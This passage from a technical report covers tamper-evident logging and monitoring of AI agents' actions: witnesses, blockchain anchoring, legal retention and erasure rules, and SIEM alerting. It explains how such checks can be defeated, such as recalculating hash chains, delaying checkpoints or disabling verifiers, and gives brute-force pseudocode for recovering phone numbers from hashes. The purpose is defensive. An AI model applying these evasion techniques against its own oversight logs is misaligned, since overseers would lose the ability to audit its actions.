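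A token proves that a version of the log existed by that time, but not that it was the only version. The company could get one token for the log ending in 558 and another for the log ending in 930. The tokens do not identify the requester, so they would not show that the same company requested both. The company could also throw away its token covering five entries and present an older one covering three. To prevent this, it should send every token to its auditor or customers on a fixed schedule.

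When a timestamping authority closes, it revokes its certificate. Its old tokens remain valid if it gives a suitable reason for the revocation, but if it gives no reason, readers must treat all of them as invalid. If somebody steals the authority's key, readers cannot trust any of its tokens, because the thief can create backdated ones. Adams and colleagues suggest using two authorities to protect against this. They also recommend timestamping old tokens again, because every signing key has a limited life.

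### Witnesses

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores checkpoints. A good witness also checks that every new checkpoint extends the previous one, which a timestamping authority does not do. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an Internet-Draft, describes the procedure:

1. The operator sends a signed checkpoint with the log's current size and hash, the size and hash from the previous checkpoint, and a consistency proof.
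2. The witness compares the previous size and hash with the last checkpoint it accepted from this log.
3. The witness uses the proof to check that the new log contains everything in the old one.
4. If both checks succeed, the witness signs the checkpoint. Otherwise it refuses and treats the failure as evidence that somebody changed the log.

In the toy Merkle tree, the root was 552 after four entries. Suppose a witness accepted that checkpoint, and the company then changed the export to 12 records. The root of all eight entries would be 562. The witness combines the old root, 552, with the digest of the four new entries, 746, and gets 334. Because this doesn't match 562, the witness does not sign.

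The witness never receives the entries. According to Mih, checkpoints reveal only the log's size and how often the operator sends them. Running a witness also takes few resources. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys that relies on witnesses, each of which needs to store only the latest checkpoint. Contacting them adds less than a second. Mih recommends keeping all the checkpoints, which makes sense if a dispute might concern an older version of the log.

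Another IETF draft, on agent records, has witnesses publish their signatures outside the control of the organisation that keeps the log, so the organisation cannot withhold an inconvenient signature.

If every reader insists on a signature from the same honest witness, the company cannot get two conflicting versions accepted. Using several witnesses protects against one that is dishonest or offline, but readers then have to decide how many signatures to require. If they require *q* signatures from a group of *n* witnesses, any two sets of signatures have at least this many witnesses in common:

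witnesses in common ≥ 2q − n

A fork succeeds only if enough witnesses sign both versions of the log. Valsorda's keyserver requires signatures from two of its three witnesses, so one witness signing both versions is enough. Geomys, the organisation that runs the keyserver, also runs one of the witnesses. It could sign both versions itself and get the second signature for each from a different outside witness, without either outsider doing anything wrong. Mih regards a witness run by the operator as only a replica. The keyserver is a demonstration, but a company that copies its policy should use only outside witnesses or require all three signatures.

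The number of machines is a poor measure of independence. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by different custodians, but one Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the network.

Several public witnesses are free, but a company should check how long each will be supported. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a witness for testing that accepts up to ten requests per second and is supported until December 2029. Transparency.dev says TrustFabric is still preparing its production witness. Help Net Security reports that Kuan plans to fund halo-record by running a witness as a service.

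### Public transparency logs

A transparency log is a public append-only log that anybody can check. The best-known ones belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates browsers use to identify websites. The support company could not publish its entries there because they contain private data. Mih adds that registering thousands of records a day would cost too much and take too long. But the company could publish its checkpoints, and anyone who read the whole transparency log would find any two that conflicted.

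The transparency log's operator could also misbehave. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that nobody has to trust this operator if readers do all the necessary checks, but that readers often forget some.

An inconsistency between checkpoints calls for an investigation but does not prove fraud, because logs can also fail by accident. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and classifies 16 as fatal. In four cases, a log published inconsistent checkpoints. Topletz (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, attributes one such failure to an outage of Amazon's storage service, after which the log automatically restored old data. In 2016 the Spanish company Izenpe accidentally created a split view after using its log's signing key for testing, and Certificate Transparency's project history records that Izenpe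 lost its status as a log operator.

A transparency log can also shut down, so a company that publishes checkpoints in one should keep its own copies of the proofs. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reports the planned retirement of one log in January 2026, with its archive still available for download.

### Public blockchains

The Agent Flight Recorder stores its checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single organisation can easily rewrite it. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and hashes the root together with the previous batch's checkpoint value. It sends the new 32-byte value and a link to the previous one to a small program on the blockchain, which also stores the batch number, the sender's address and the time. If the same sender later submits a different value for that batch, the first one counts and the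 second is evidence of misbehaviour.

Readers still have to know which program and sender address belong to the company. If the company gave the regulator one address and the lawyer another, it could anchor a different version of the log under each. Witnesses have a similar limitation. Mih acknowledges that a checkpoint cannot prove that a log is the operator's only one. The company should therefore specify the log's identity in its contracts or publish it where everyone can find it.

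The table compares the five methods:

| Method | Whom readers must trust | Who can verify | Cost | If the operator disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The operator and the storage provider | Anyone with access to the account | Storage fees | The data may vanish when the account closes |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Anyone with the checkpoint and its token | Low | Tokens still work if someone else has copies |
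| Witness | Enough of the witnesses to prevent a fork | Anyone with the signed checkpoint and the witnesses' public keys | Free or low | The witnesses still have the latest checkpoint |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless others check it | Anyone with the checkpoint and its proof | Low | The checkpoint remains in the log or its archive |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Anyone with the entry and its proof | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per checkpoint | The checkpoint remains on the blockchain |

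Whichever method the company chooses, it also needs a copy of the log outside its own systems. If it goes bankrupt and somebody wipes its servers, the checkpoint will show that a log of five entries existed but not what was in them.

### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which parts of their design detect which kinds of tampering. They generated artificial agent activity and recorded it in five configurations, each of which added one layer to the last:

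- Baseline: plain JSON logging
- Schema: the eight-field format, encoded in deterministic CBOR
- Chain: a SHA-256 hash chain
- Merkle: a Merkle tree for every 100 events
- Full: anchoring on a blockchain

They then edited, deleted and reordered events in a log of 10,000. They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its last two events. To test forks, they used a separate recorder to create a second version of the log from each position, and compared it with the values anchored from the original.

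| Configuration | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, because no later event contains its hash. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on which positions the researchers tested. If they had tested all 10,000, the chain would have missed one, for a rate of 99.99%.

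A more serious limitation is that the simulated attacker apparently did not recalculate the later hashes. The paper explains that the chain detected changes because the next event still contained the old hash. If the attacker had recalculated all the later hashes, the chain alone would not have detected any edits, deletions or reordering.

The 100% result for the Merkle configuration similarly assumes that an attacker who alters events cannot also replace the hashes saved when their batch was sealed. The verifier compares each event with those hashes, so an attacker who could change both would escape detection. The test log also consisted of exactly 100 full batches, so every event was sealed. In normal use, up to 99 recent events would still be waiting to be sealed.

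The fork test is the most relevant to a dishonest operator. The second version in this test is a complete log with correct hashes, which is also what an operator produces by rewriting its log and destroying the original. The system detected all ten forks with an anchor and none without one.

These results follow from how hashes work, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype uses them correctly. A witness with the same values would have caught the same forks. The test included no other kind of anchor, so it does not show that a blockchain is better than a witness.

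They also measured the time and storage each configuration needs, using 30 runs of 10,000 events:

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.3 microseconds | 30.7 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Schema | 6.0 microseconds | 10.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| Chain | 48.2 microseconds | 76.8 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| Merkle | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
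| Full | 47.6 microseconds | 30.0 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes in total, although the paper describes these figures as what the system adds. Compared with plain logging, it adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Plain logging was a slow baseline because Python's JSON encoder took longer than the CBOR one. Compared with the schema alone, the other layers add about 42 microseconds. All of these delays are too short to matter.

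Every hundredth event takes much longer, 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to build a tree and sign a blockchain transaction. That time excludes sending the transaction over the network, but a real system could do all three steps in the background. A company with 200,000 entries a day would need about 100 megabytes of storage daily.

The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real SWE-agent sessions. There the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4.

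### How often to send a checkpoint

Entries written since the last checkpoint have no outside protection. More frequent checkpoints shorten this unprotected window but cost more:

```
window = events per checkpoint × average time between events
price  = (total events ÷ events per checkpoint) × fee per checkpoint
```

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work required for 100 checkpoints on a test blockchain and used this to estimate the fees. A checkpoint would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about $0.0023 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. The estimates assume that ether, Ethereum's currency, costs $2,500 and that a unit of computing work costs 30 billionths of an ether on Ethereum and 0.01 billionths on the layer-2 network, but actual prices fluctuate.

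For 100,000 events at one per second, the estimates are:

| Events per checkpoint | Unprotected window | Checkpoints | Price on Ethereum | Price on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

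A company that logs 200,000 entries a day and sends one checkpoint per 100 entries would send 2,000 checkpoints a day, or about one every 43 seconds. This would cost $4.59 a day on the layer-2 network and $13,770 a day on Ethereum.

Sending a checkpoint after a set number of entries works poorly for agents that are rarely active. An agent that writes 50 entries a week would take two weeks to fill a batch, and its operator could change the entries throughout that time. Sending checkpoints at fixed time intervals is safer. The support agent's email finished at 14:07:31, so a checkpoint every minute would protect its entry from about 14:08. With hourly checkpoints, an employee who learned of the leak at 14:30 would have half an hour to remove the entry. The company could also send an extra checkpoint after any action with a high risk score.

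A dishonest operator might delay a checkpoint to gain time to edit the log. Mih therefore requires operators who publish checkpoints to declare a maximum interval between them, so that witnesses can notice when one is missing. Somebody then has to investigate, because a witness can't tell a deliberate delay from a network fault.

### Blockchain or witness

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. Suppose the support agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result harms a customer. Each company might reject the other's choice of witness. Neither company controls a public blockchain, and its records do not depend on any one organisation staying in business.

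Companies whose agents work together usually have a contract, which can name the witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also uses a blockchain but acknowledges that either alternative could support the same kind of evidence, as long as the designer states clearly whom readers have to trust.

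The 12,000 customers in the example may have had no say in choosing the witnesses, but they could reasonably trust the signatures of several organisations with no ties to the company, just as people accept a document from a notary whom somebody else hired. A blockchain also requires agreement, since readers have to know the right address.

Witnesses also have a practical advantage because they refuse to sign a checkpoint that conflicts with an earlier one. With the Agent Flight Recorder, readers have to check for themselves that the batches on the blockchain follow one another. Many layer-2 networks rely on a single computer to order transactions, so checkpoints may arrive late if it fails.

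Outside witnesses are probably enough for the checkpoints the support company sends every minute. The company could also put one checkpoint a day on a blockchain, in case the witnesses shut down or collude with someone inside the company. At the paper's prices, this would cost about $2,500 a year on Ethereum or less than a dollar a year on a layer-2 network.

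## Keeping and erasing records under the law

A company that logs its agents' actions in the European Union has to follow both the EU AI Act, which sets a minimum period for keeping some logs, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how long anyone may keep personal data. A log designed never to change can make it hard to obey both.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives scoring credit applications, filtering CVs and pricing insurance as examples. The example company's agent only answers customers' questions and issues small refunds, so the duties probably do not apply to the company. They would apply if the agent also decided which customers could buy on credit. The article's claim that developers' agents are probably high-risk therefore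 seems too broad.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. The article lists specific contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

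Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 19 mentions data-protection law as a possible exception.

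None of the three articles names a cryptographic method. A Help Net Security piece, whose author is building a log-signing tool, argues that a signed chain will satisfy the aim of Article 12 if the agent cannot access the signing key. But a signed log would still fall short if it left out the events Article 12 covers. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email".

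The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was due to enter into force three days later. Older guides, including Help Net Security's, still give 2 August 2026 as the date for Annex III.

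A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly later. An operator that regularly replaces its agent's model or tools may lose this exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

### Two unfinished standards

Developers who want more detail are waiting for two standards on AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. In July, a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's standards portal still listed both as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

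The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) plans to publish the standard now in draft as prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. Some of the draft's requirements depend on ISO/IEC 24970, so a delay to that international standard could affect the European one.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard can give companies legal protection only after the Commission has reviewed it, found it satisfactory, and submitted its reference to the Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard can then benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

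The draft may change, but it is worth planning for its rule that if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Customers may not discover a leak of their data until a year later, when logs kept for only six months would no longer cover it. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can provide.

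### Brokers and card payments

Some industries have stricter rules. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how brokers and dealers preserve required records. Until the SEC amended it in 2022, electronic records had to be kept in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers and dealers can now instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable. They must be able to recreate the original record from this trail. A hash chain alone does not meet that requirement, because it cannot restore the original.

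Card companies impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) through contracts. Under Requirement 10 of version 4.0.1, companies bound by it must protect log files from modification, promptly back them up to a central server or to media that is hard to modify, and use software that raises an alert if existing log data changes. Write-once storage is one way to meet these rules but is not mandatory.

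| Rule | Applies to | Required protection | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | No specific method | Six months |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Required records of US brokers and dealers | Write-once storage or an audit trail that can restore the original | Three or six years for many records |
| PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | Systems that handle card data or affect its security | Protection from modification, backups and alerts about changes | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |

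PCI DSS also restricts what a log may contain. Merchants may not keep a card's security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. A customer might type the code into a support chat, so the recorder has to remove it before writing the entry.

### When a customer asks for erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, for example because the company no longer needs it. But the company may keep data that another law requires it to keep, or that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. If a customer in the example asks for erasure a week after the leak, the company can probably keep the entries about the leak because it may need them in court.

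These exceptions last only as long as the reason for them. The GDPR also prohibits keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires, even if nobody asks for erasure. The company therefore needs a schedule for erasing old data and a way to suspend the schedule during a dispute.

Deleting a whole entry would break the hash chain, and so would blanking out a customer's name. The solution is to keep the sensitive content, called the payload, outside the chain. The chain then contains only a short record with a hash of the payload. For the support agent's email, the record might look like this:

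```json
{
  "sequence": 10,
  "finished_at": "2026-11-12T14:07:31.482Z",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "payload_id": "p-7f3a",
  "payload_sha256": "c41d...9b",
  "previous_entry_sha256": "83be...15"
}
```

The recipient, subject, text and customer number move to the payload. The company can later erase the payload without changing the record, so every hash in the chain still matches.

Deleting the payload from the main database may leave copies in backups or write-once storage. If the recorder encrypts each payload with a separate key, the company can instead destroy that key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Unencrypted copies, such as those in a search index or an analyst's spreadsheet, remain readable.

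### Keys that can be derived again

The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts payloads in this way, but its keys are designed mainly for selective disclosure. Bindschaedler and colleagues want an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand to receive the keys for only those three. The recorder starts with one master secret and uses HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, in two steps:

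```
epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch number)
event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier)
```

An epoch is one of the recorder's 100-event batches. An auditor with one event key cannot use it to derive the epoch key or the keys of other events. However, anyone who obtains the epoch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

The hierarchy makes erasure harder because a company that destroys only the email's key can derive it again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that erasure requires destroying or re-wrapping the epoch key material. Destroying it makes up to 99 other payloads unreadable unless the company first re-encrypts them under new keys.

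Even this is not enough if the company keeps the master secret, because it can use the first formula to recreate the epoch key from that secret and the epoch number. With the formulas as published, the company must destroy the master secret to erase the data, and it then loses access to every payload that still depends on that secret.

A simpler design encrypts each payload with its own random key, which can't be derived from anything else. The company keeps these keys in a separate table, encrypted under a master key, and erases a payload by deleting its key from the table. At 32 bytes per key, a company that logs 200,000 entries a day would add about 6.4 megabytes of keys each day.

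The table needs backups, because losing it would make the whole log unreadable. But a deleted key remains in those backups, so the erasure is complete only when the last backup containing it expires. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, it should count those days in the retention period.

### How aiAuthZ redacts an entry

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, encrypts all sensitive columns in its database under a single master key. When a row exceeds the retention period, the gateway keeps the row but clears its encrypted payload and marks the row as redacted. It then records the redaction in the log. The chain can still be verified because the row's hash covers a digest of the content, not the encrypted payload.

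Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the step he describes deletes encrypted data rather than a key. Someone with the master key and an old backup of the database could still read the payload. The gateway cannot destroy the master key to erase one customer's data, because that would make every other row unreadable.

The entry about the redaction is worth copying because, without it, an auditor could not distinguish routine erasure from an attempt to hide evidence. It should include the reason and the approver's name, and the recorder should write it before the payload is erased. Otherwise, an employee might erase the payload of the customer export and later claim to have been protecting the customers' privacy. Requiring a second person to approve any erasure outside the normal schedule would make this harder.

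### Recovering a phone number from its hash

Both systems keep a hash of the content after the content is gone. This is safe only if nobody can guess the content. Otherwise an attacker can hash every possible input and look for a match.

Suppose the log contains the SHA-256 hash of a customer's phone number. The country code is known, and nine digits follow it, so there are 10⁹, or one billion, possible numbers. An attacker proceeds as follows:

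```
for number from 000000000 to 999999999:
    if SHA256(country code + number) = stored hash:
        print number and stop
```

An ordinary computer can easily compute 10 million hashes per second, and at that rate the search takes at most 100 seconds. The attacker can also save the results in a table and use it to look up every other phone number in the log almost instantly.

Hashing the whole payload may not prevent this guessing. If the attacker knows the wording of a standard reply and only the phone number varies, there are still only a billion possibilities to try. A refund with 100,000 possible customers and 10,000 possible amounts also has only a billion combinations.

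A common remedy is a salt, a random value that the recorder adds to the input before hashing it. Using a different salt for each entry makes the attacker's table useless. But if the recorder stores the salt in plain text beside the hash, the attacker can include it in the calculation and find each phone number in another 100 seconds.

The random value therefore has to be secret. The recorder should generate 32 random bytes for each payload, include them in the hash, and store them only inside the encrypted payload. Destroying the payload's key then makes the random value unreadable too. An attacker who wanted to test a phone number would also have to guess the random value, which has 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

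The separate hashes that let an auditor check recipients against the approved addresses need the same protection. Otherwise, anyone else with the log can test a list of customers' addresses against those hashes. If each field has its own secret value, the company can give the auditor only the values for the emails under investigation.

### Hashed data is usually still personal data

European data-protection authorities do not consider hashing enough to exempt personal data from the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national authorities until 2018, classified hashing as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). It warned that someone who knows the range of possible inputs can hash them all to find a match, and that a salt makes this harder but may not prevent it. Pseudonymised data generally remains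 personal data for a company that can link it back to a person.

The authorities look more favourably on secrets that the company destroys. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority, CNIL, said that deleting the secret key used to compute a hash could have an effect close to erasure, but it did not declare the two legally equivalent. Bindschaedler and colleagues present destroying keys as a technical measure, not as proof of compliance with the GDPR.

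Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who has it, because some holders may have no reasonable way to identify the person. A witness that stores only the log's size and latest hash is therefore unlikely to hold personal data. The same data is more likely to be personal for the support company, because it has the customer database.

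The records left in the chain can also identify people. If the company knows that one customer was chatting with the agent at 14:07, it can tell from the time and the tool name what the agent did in that customer's session. The records therefore need a retention limit of their own. Once entries pass that limit, the company can delete them and keep only the hash of the last one deleted. In the toy chain, it could delete the first five entries and keep the digest 558, and a verifier could still check everything from entry 6 onwards.

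### What nobody can check after erasure

While the payload exists, an auditor can use the record and its proof to check that the entry belongs to the log and has not changed. The auditor can also use the payload and its key to see what the agent did, and confirm that this content matches the hash in the record. After erasure, the auditor can make only the first check.

An auditor could still confirm that the agent used the email tool at 14:07 and that the entry was the tenth in the log. But the log would no longer show who received the email, what it said or whether it included the customer file. The auditor therefore could not check whether the email followed a rule about approved recipients. Nobody could recalculate the risk score of 100 either, because it depends on the recipient and the attachment.

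Once the secret random value is gone, a recipient who kept an exact copy of the payload can no longer prove that it matches the log, because nobody can recompute the hash. With a plain hash, the recipient could still do so, but any method that lets a recipient test a copy also lets an attacker test guesses. A customer who expects a dispute should therefore ask for the payload, its random value and the proof before the retention period ends.

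The company can preserve some conclusions by having an outside auditor check the payloads shortly before erasing them. The auditor could sign an entry stating that the email broke policy version 7, without naming the recipient. Later readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement, since they could not repeat the check.

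## Sending the log to a SIEM

The support agent's email has a risk score of 100, which is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the example company, an exporter (a small program next to the gateway) converts each new log entry into a format the SIEM accepts and sends it. The SIEM splits the entry into fields, applies its detection rules, and alerts a security analyst if a rule matches. Each of these steps can lose information or delay the alert.

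### Four formats and their severity scales

Syslog is a long-established protocol for sending log messages between machines. Its current standard is *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009), also known as RFC 5424. IANA's *syslog Parameters*, the official registry of syslog codes, lists severities from 0 for an emergency to 7 for debugging messages. In the other three formats, a higher number means a more serious event.

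Records in the March 2026 version of Sharif's format can be sent over syslog, but their severity depends on the action's outcome rather than its risk. A successful action gets a 6 ("informational") and a denied one gets a 5 ("notice"). The email that leaked 12,000 customer records would therefore be marked as less severe than a blocked attempt to send it. The syslog message also contains the full record, including any risk score, so the SIEM should read the score from the record.

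The SIEM maker ArcSight developed Common Event Format (CEF), which represents each event as a line of text with a fixed header and a list of named values. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) and Elastic Common Schema (ECS) instead define shared field names, so one search works on logs from many products.

| Format | Field | Scale | Value for the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syslog | Severity | 0 (emergency) to 7 (debug) | 6 by outcome, or 2 (critical) if the company maps it by risk |
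| CEF | Severity | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| OCSF | `severity_id` | 1 (informational) to 6 (fatal) | 5 (critical) |
| ECS | `event.risk_score_norm` | 0 to 100 | 100 |

ECS suits the example best. Elastic's *Event fields* lists one field for the original risk score and another for the same score on a 0 to 100 scale, so the company doesn't have to convert anything.

Events rated 6, the top of the OCSF scale, can lose their rating in Splunk, a widely used SIEM. When Splunk translates OCSF data-security findings into its own fields, it recognises only levels 1 to 5 and labels everything else "unknown", so the most serious events would look as if nobody had rated them. An email that nobody can recall seems to belong at level 6, which Tenzir's *base event* page calls "fatal" and defines as an error that it is too late to remedy.

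OCSF now has an optional set of fields for AI operations in version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. These fields describe the model and the context of its messages, as lmodel's *AiOperationProfile* shows. They have no obvious place for an entry's hash or risk score, which have to go elsewhere. AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to ratify OCSF as a standard by June 2026, but the standard was still a draft in late August, judging by the title of the Russian Federation's *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026).

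### The email as a CEF line

Micro Focus' *What is CEF?* gives the order of the header: format version, vendor, product, product version, event type, event name and severity. The email's entry could look like this, with line breaks added for readability:

```
Nov 12 14:07:31 tool-gateway-1 CEF:1|ExampleCompany|ToolGateway|1.0|
send_email|Agent sent email|10|
externalId=e-0010 end=Nov 12 2026 14:07:31.482 UTC
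suser=support-agent-3 duser=lists@outside-firm.example
fname=customers.csv fileHash=7e19...c3 outcome=accepted_by_mail_server
cs1Label=session_id cs1=s-4471 cs2Label=entry_sha256 cs2=41bc...e8
cn1Label=sequence cn1=10 cn2Label=risk_score cn2=100
```

The severity is the risk score divided by 10 and rounded up. Rounding down would give the draft reply, which has a risk score of 5, a severity of 0. Micro Focus counts 0 as "low", but it means "unknown" in version 27 of OpenText's *Implementing ArcSight Common Event Format (CEF)*. Rounding up gives 1, which is "low" in both.

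Every score from 91 to 100 becomes a severity of 10. When the company finds the manager's approval two days later and lowers the score from 100 to 85, the severity changes only from 10 to 9, and both count as "very high". An analyst who filters by these labels would miss the correction, so the line also includes the exact score in the field `cn2`.

The CEF line omits much of the original entry, including the points that make up the score. It also doesn't show that version 7 of the policy permitted any recipient, that nobody was cc'd, or that the agent's sources included a customer's message. The exporter could add more named values, but CEF has no natural way to represent nested lists, so it is more practical to include the entry's identifier and let the analyst look up the original.

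### Why a parsed entry fails its hash check

The hash 41bc...e8 covers the exact bytes the gateway wrote, which differ from the bytes of the CEF line. The SIEM then changes the data again. For example, Elastic's *Decode CEF processor fields fields* describes a decoder that stores the severity as `cef.severity`. Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF* reports that its parser has flattened nested raw data since November 2025, joining the names at each level with underscores. The recipient, stored in `to` inside `arguments`, would end up in a field called `arguments_to`, and nobody could tell from that name whether the original had one level or two.

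Some exporters rewrite entries before they leave the machine. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, an operator's guide to a program that coordinates agents, shows the same kind of event in the log and in an export. The export stores the time as a number instead of text, merges two fields into one, and omits the previous entry's authentication code. Even someone with the secret key could not recalculate the entry's own code from this version.

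The remedy is to send the entry's hash and sequence number to the SIEM as ordinary fields and keep the original bytes elsewhere. To check the email, an investigator fetches entry 10 from the original log, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash in the SIEM. This checks only the original entry, because editing the recipient in the SIEM would leave the hash there unchanged. A report that relies on the entry should therefore quote the original log.

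ECS has a field for the raw message and one for its hash, but the gateway's hash needs a separate field. If the exporter sends CEF, the raw message is the CEF line, not the gateway's entry. If the SIEM calculates the hash when the message arrives, that hash can't be used to detect changes made before then.

### Duplicates, late entries and gaps

Exporters usually send entries in batches. Bernstein's sample configuration has a batch size of 100 and an interval of 30 seconds. If a batch fails, the program retries after increasingly long delays and eventually stops. The operator then has to resend the entries from the log.

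If the SIEM stores a batch but fails to confirm it, the exporter sends the batch again, which creates duplicates. If two entries have the same identifier and hash, the SIEM can discard one of them. If the identifiers match but the hashes differ, two versions of the entry exist, and somebody should investigate.

A detection rule can miss entries that arrive late. Suppose the connection to the SIEM fails at 14:05 and returns at 14:25. The email's entry is timestamped 14:07 but arrives 18 minutes later. A rule that runs every five minutes and examines only events from the previous five would miss it. ECS has separate fields for when an event happened and when it reached the central store. Rules should select entries by arrival time, then sort them by event time.

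Sequence numbers reveal missing entries. If the SIEM has entries 8 and 10 but not 9, it should wait a few minutes in case 9 is late, then request a resend and raise an alert if it still doesn't arrive. The numbers should run through the whole log instead of restarting with each session, because otherwise a session that never arrived would leave no gap.

Missing entries at the end of the log leave no gap in the sequence numbers, so the gateway should also send a "still alive" message every minute with the latest sequence number and hash. If the 14:08 message contains sequence number 10 and the SIEM has only eight entries, two are missing. If no message arrives for several minutes, the SIEM should raise an alert. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events that a client sends with those that the monitoring system receives. An intruder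 who controls the gateway could still send false numbers.

Sessions can also stop without a closing entry, for example after a crash. Sharif calls these orphaned and recommends that the monitoring system add a closing record marked as a failure. The record should be labeled as written by the monitoring system, or an investigator might think the agent wrote it.

### When verification fails

Somebody also has to check the chain regularly. Bernstein's guide suggests running its verifier every 15 minutes and paging the person on call if it finds an error. Sharif allows up to an hour to alert the operator of a high-risk system. In the example, an agent could email many more files in an hour.

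An intruder can easily switch off a scheduled check that runs on the gateway's own machine. It is safer to run the verifier on another machine and have it report every result to the SIEM, including successes. The SIEM can then treat a missing result as a failure.

A failed check does not always mean tampering. According to Bernstein, a crash can leave a half-written last line, and an operator may have changed the key without closing the old chain. The guide recommends the following response:

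1. Copy the damaged log to read-only storage before restarting anything.
2. Save the verifier's full output.
3. Compare the suspect entries with the SIEM's copy to find out which fields changed.
4. Preserve the damaged chain and start a new one.

The operator should never recalculate the old hashes to make the check pass, because this destroys the evidence.

### Adding up risk per identity

A SIEM can combine several moderately risky actions into one alert. Splunk says its risk-based alerting does this in two stages. The first set of rules examines the raw events, gives suspicious ones a risk score, and writes the results to a separate risk index. A company using it can adjust these scores, for example by multiplying them by 1.5 for administrators. The second set of rules searches the index for users or machines whose total score is too high.

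The Splunk documentation for version 7.3.2 includes the query for one of the default rules. In simplified form, it is:

```
total = sum of risk scores for one identity over the last 24 hours
alert if total > 100
```

A current template in Splunk's *Guidelines to create a custom finding-based detection* uses the same threshold. Suppose the company copies the gateway's scores for all five actions into the risk index:

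| Action | Score | Agent's total | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a record | 15 | 15 | No |
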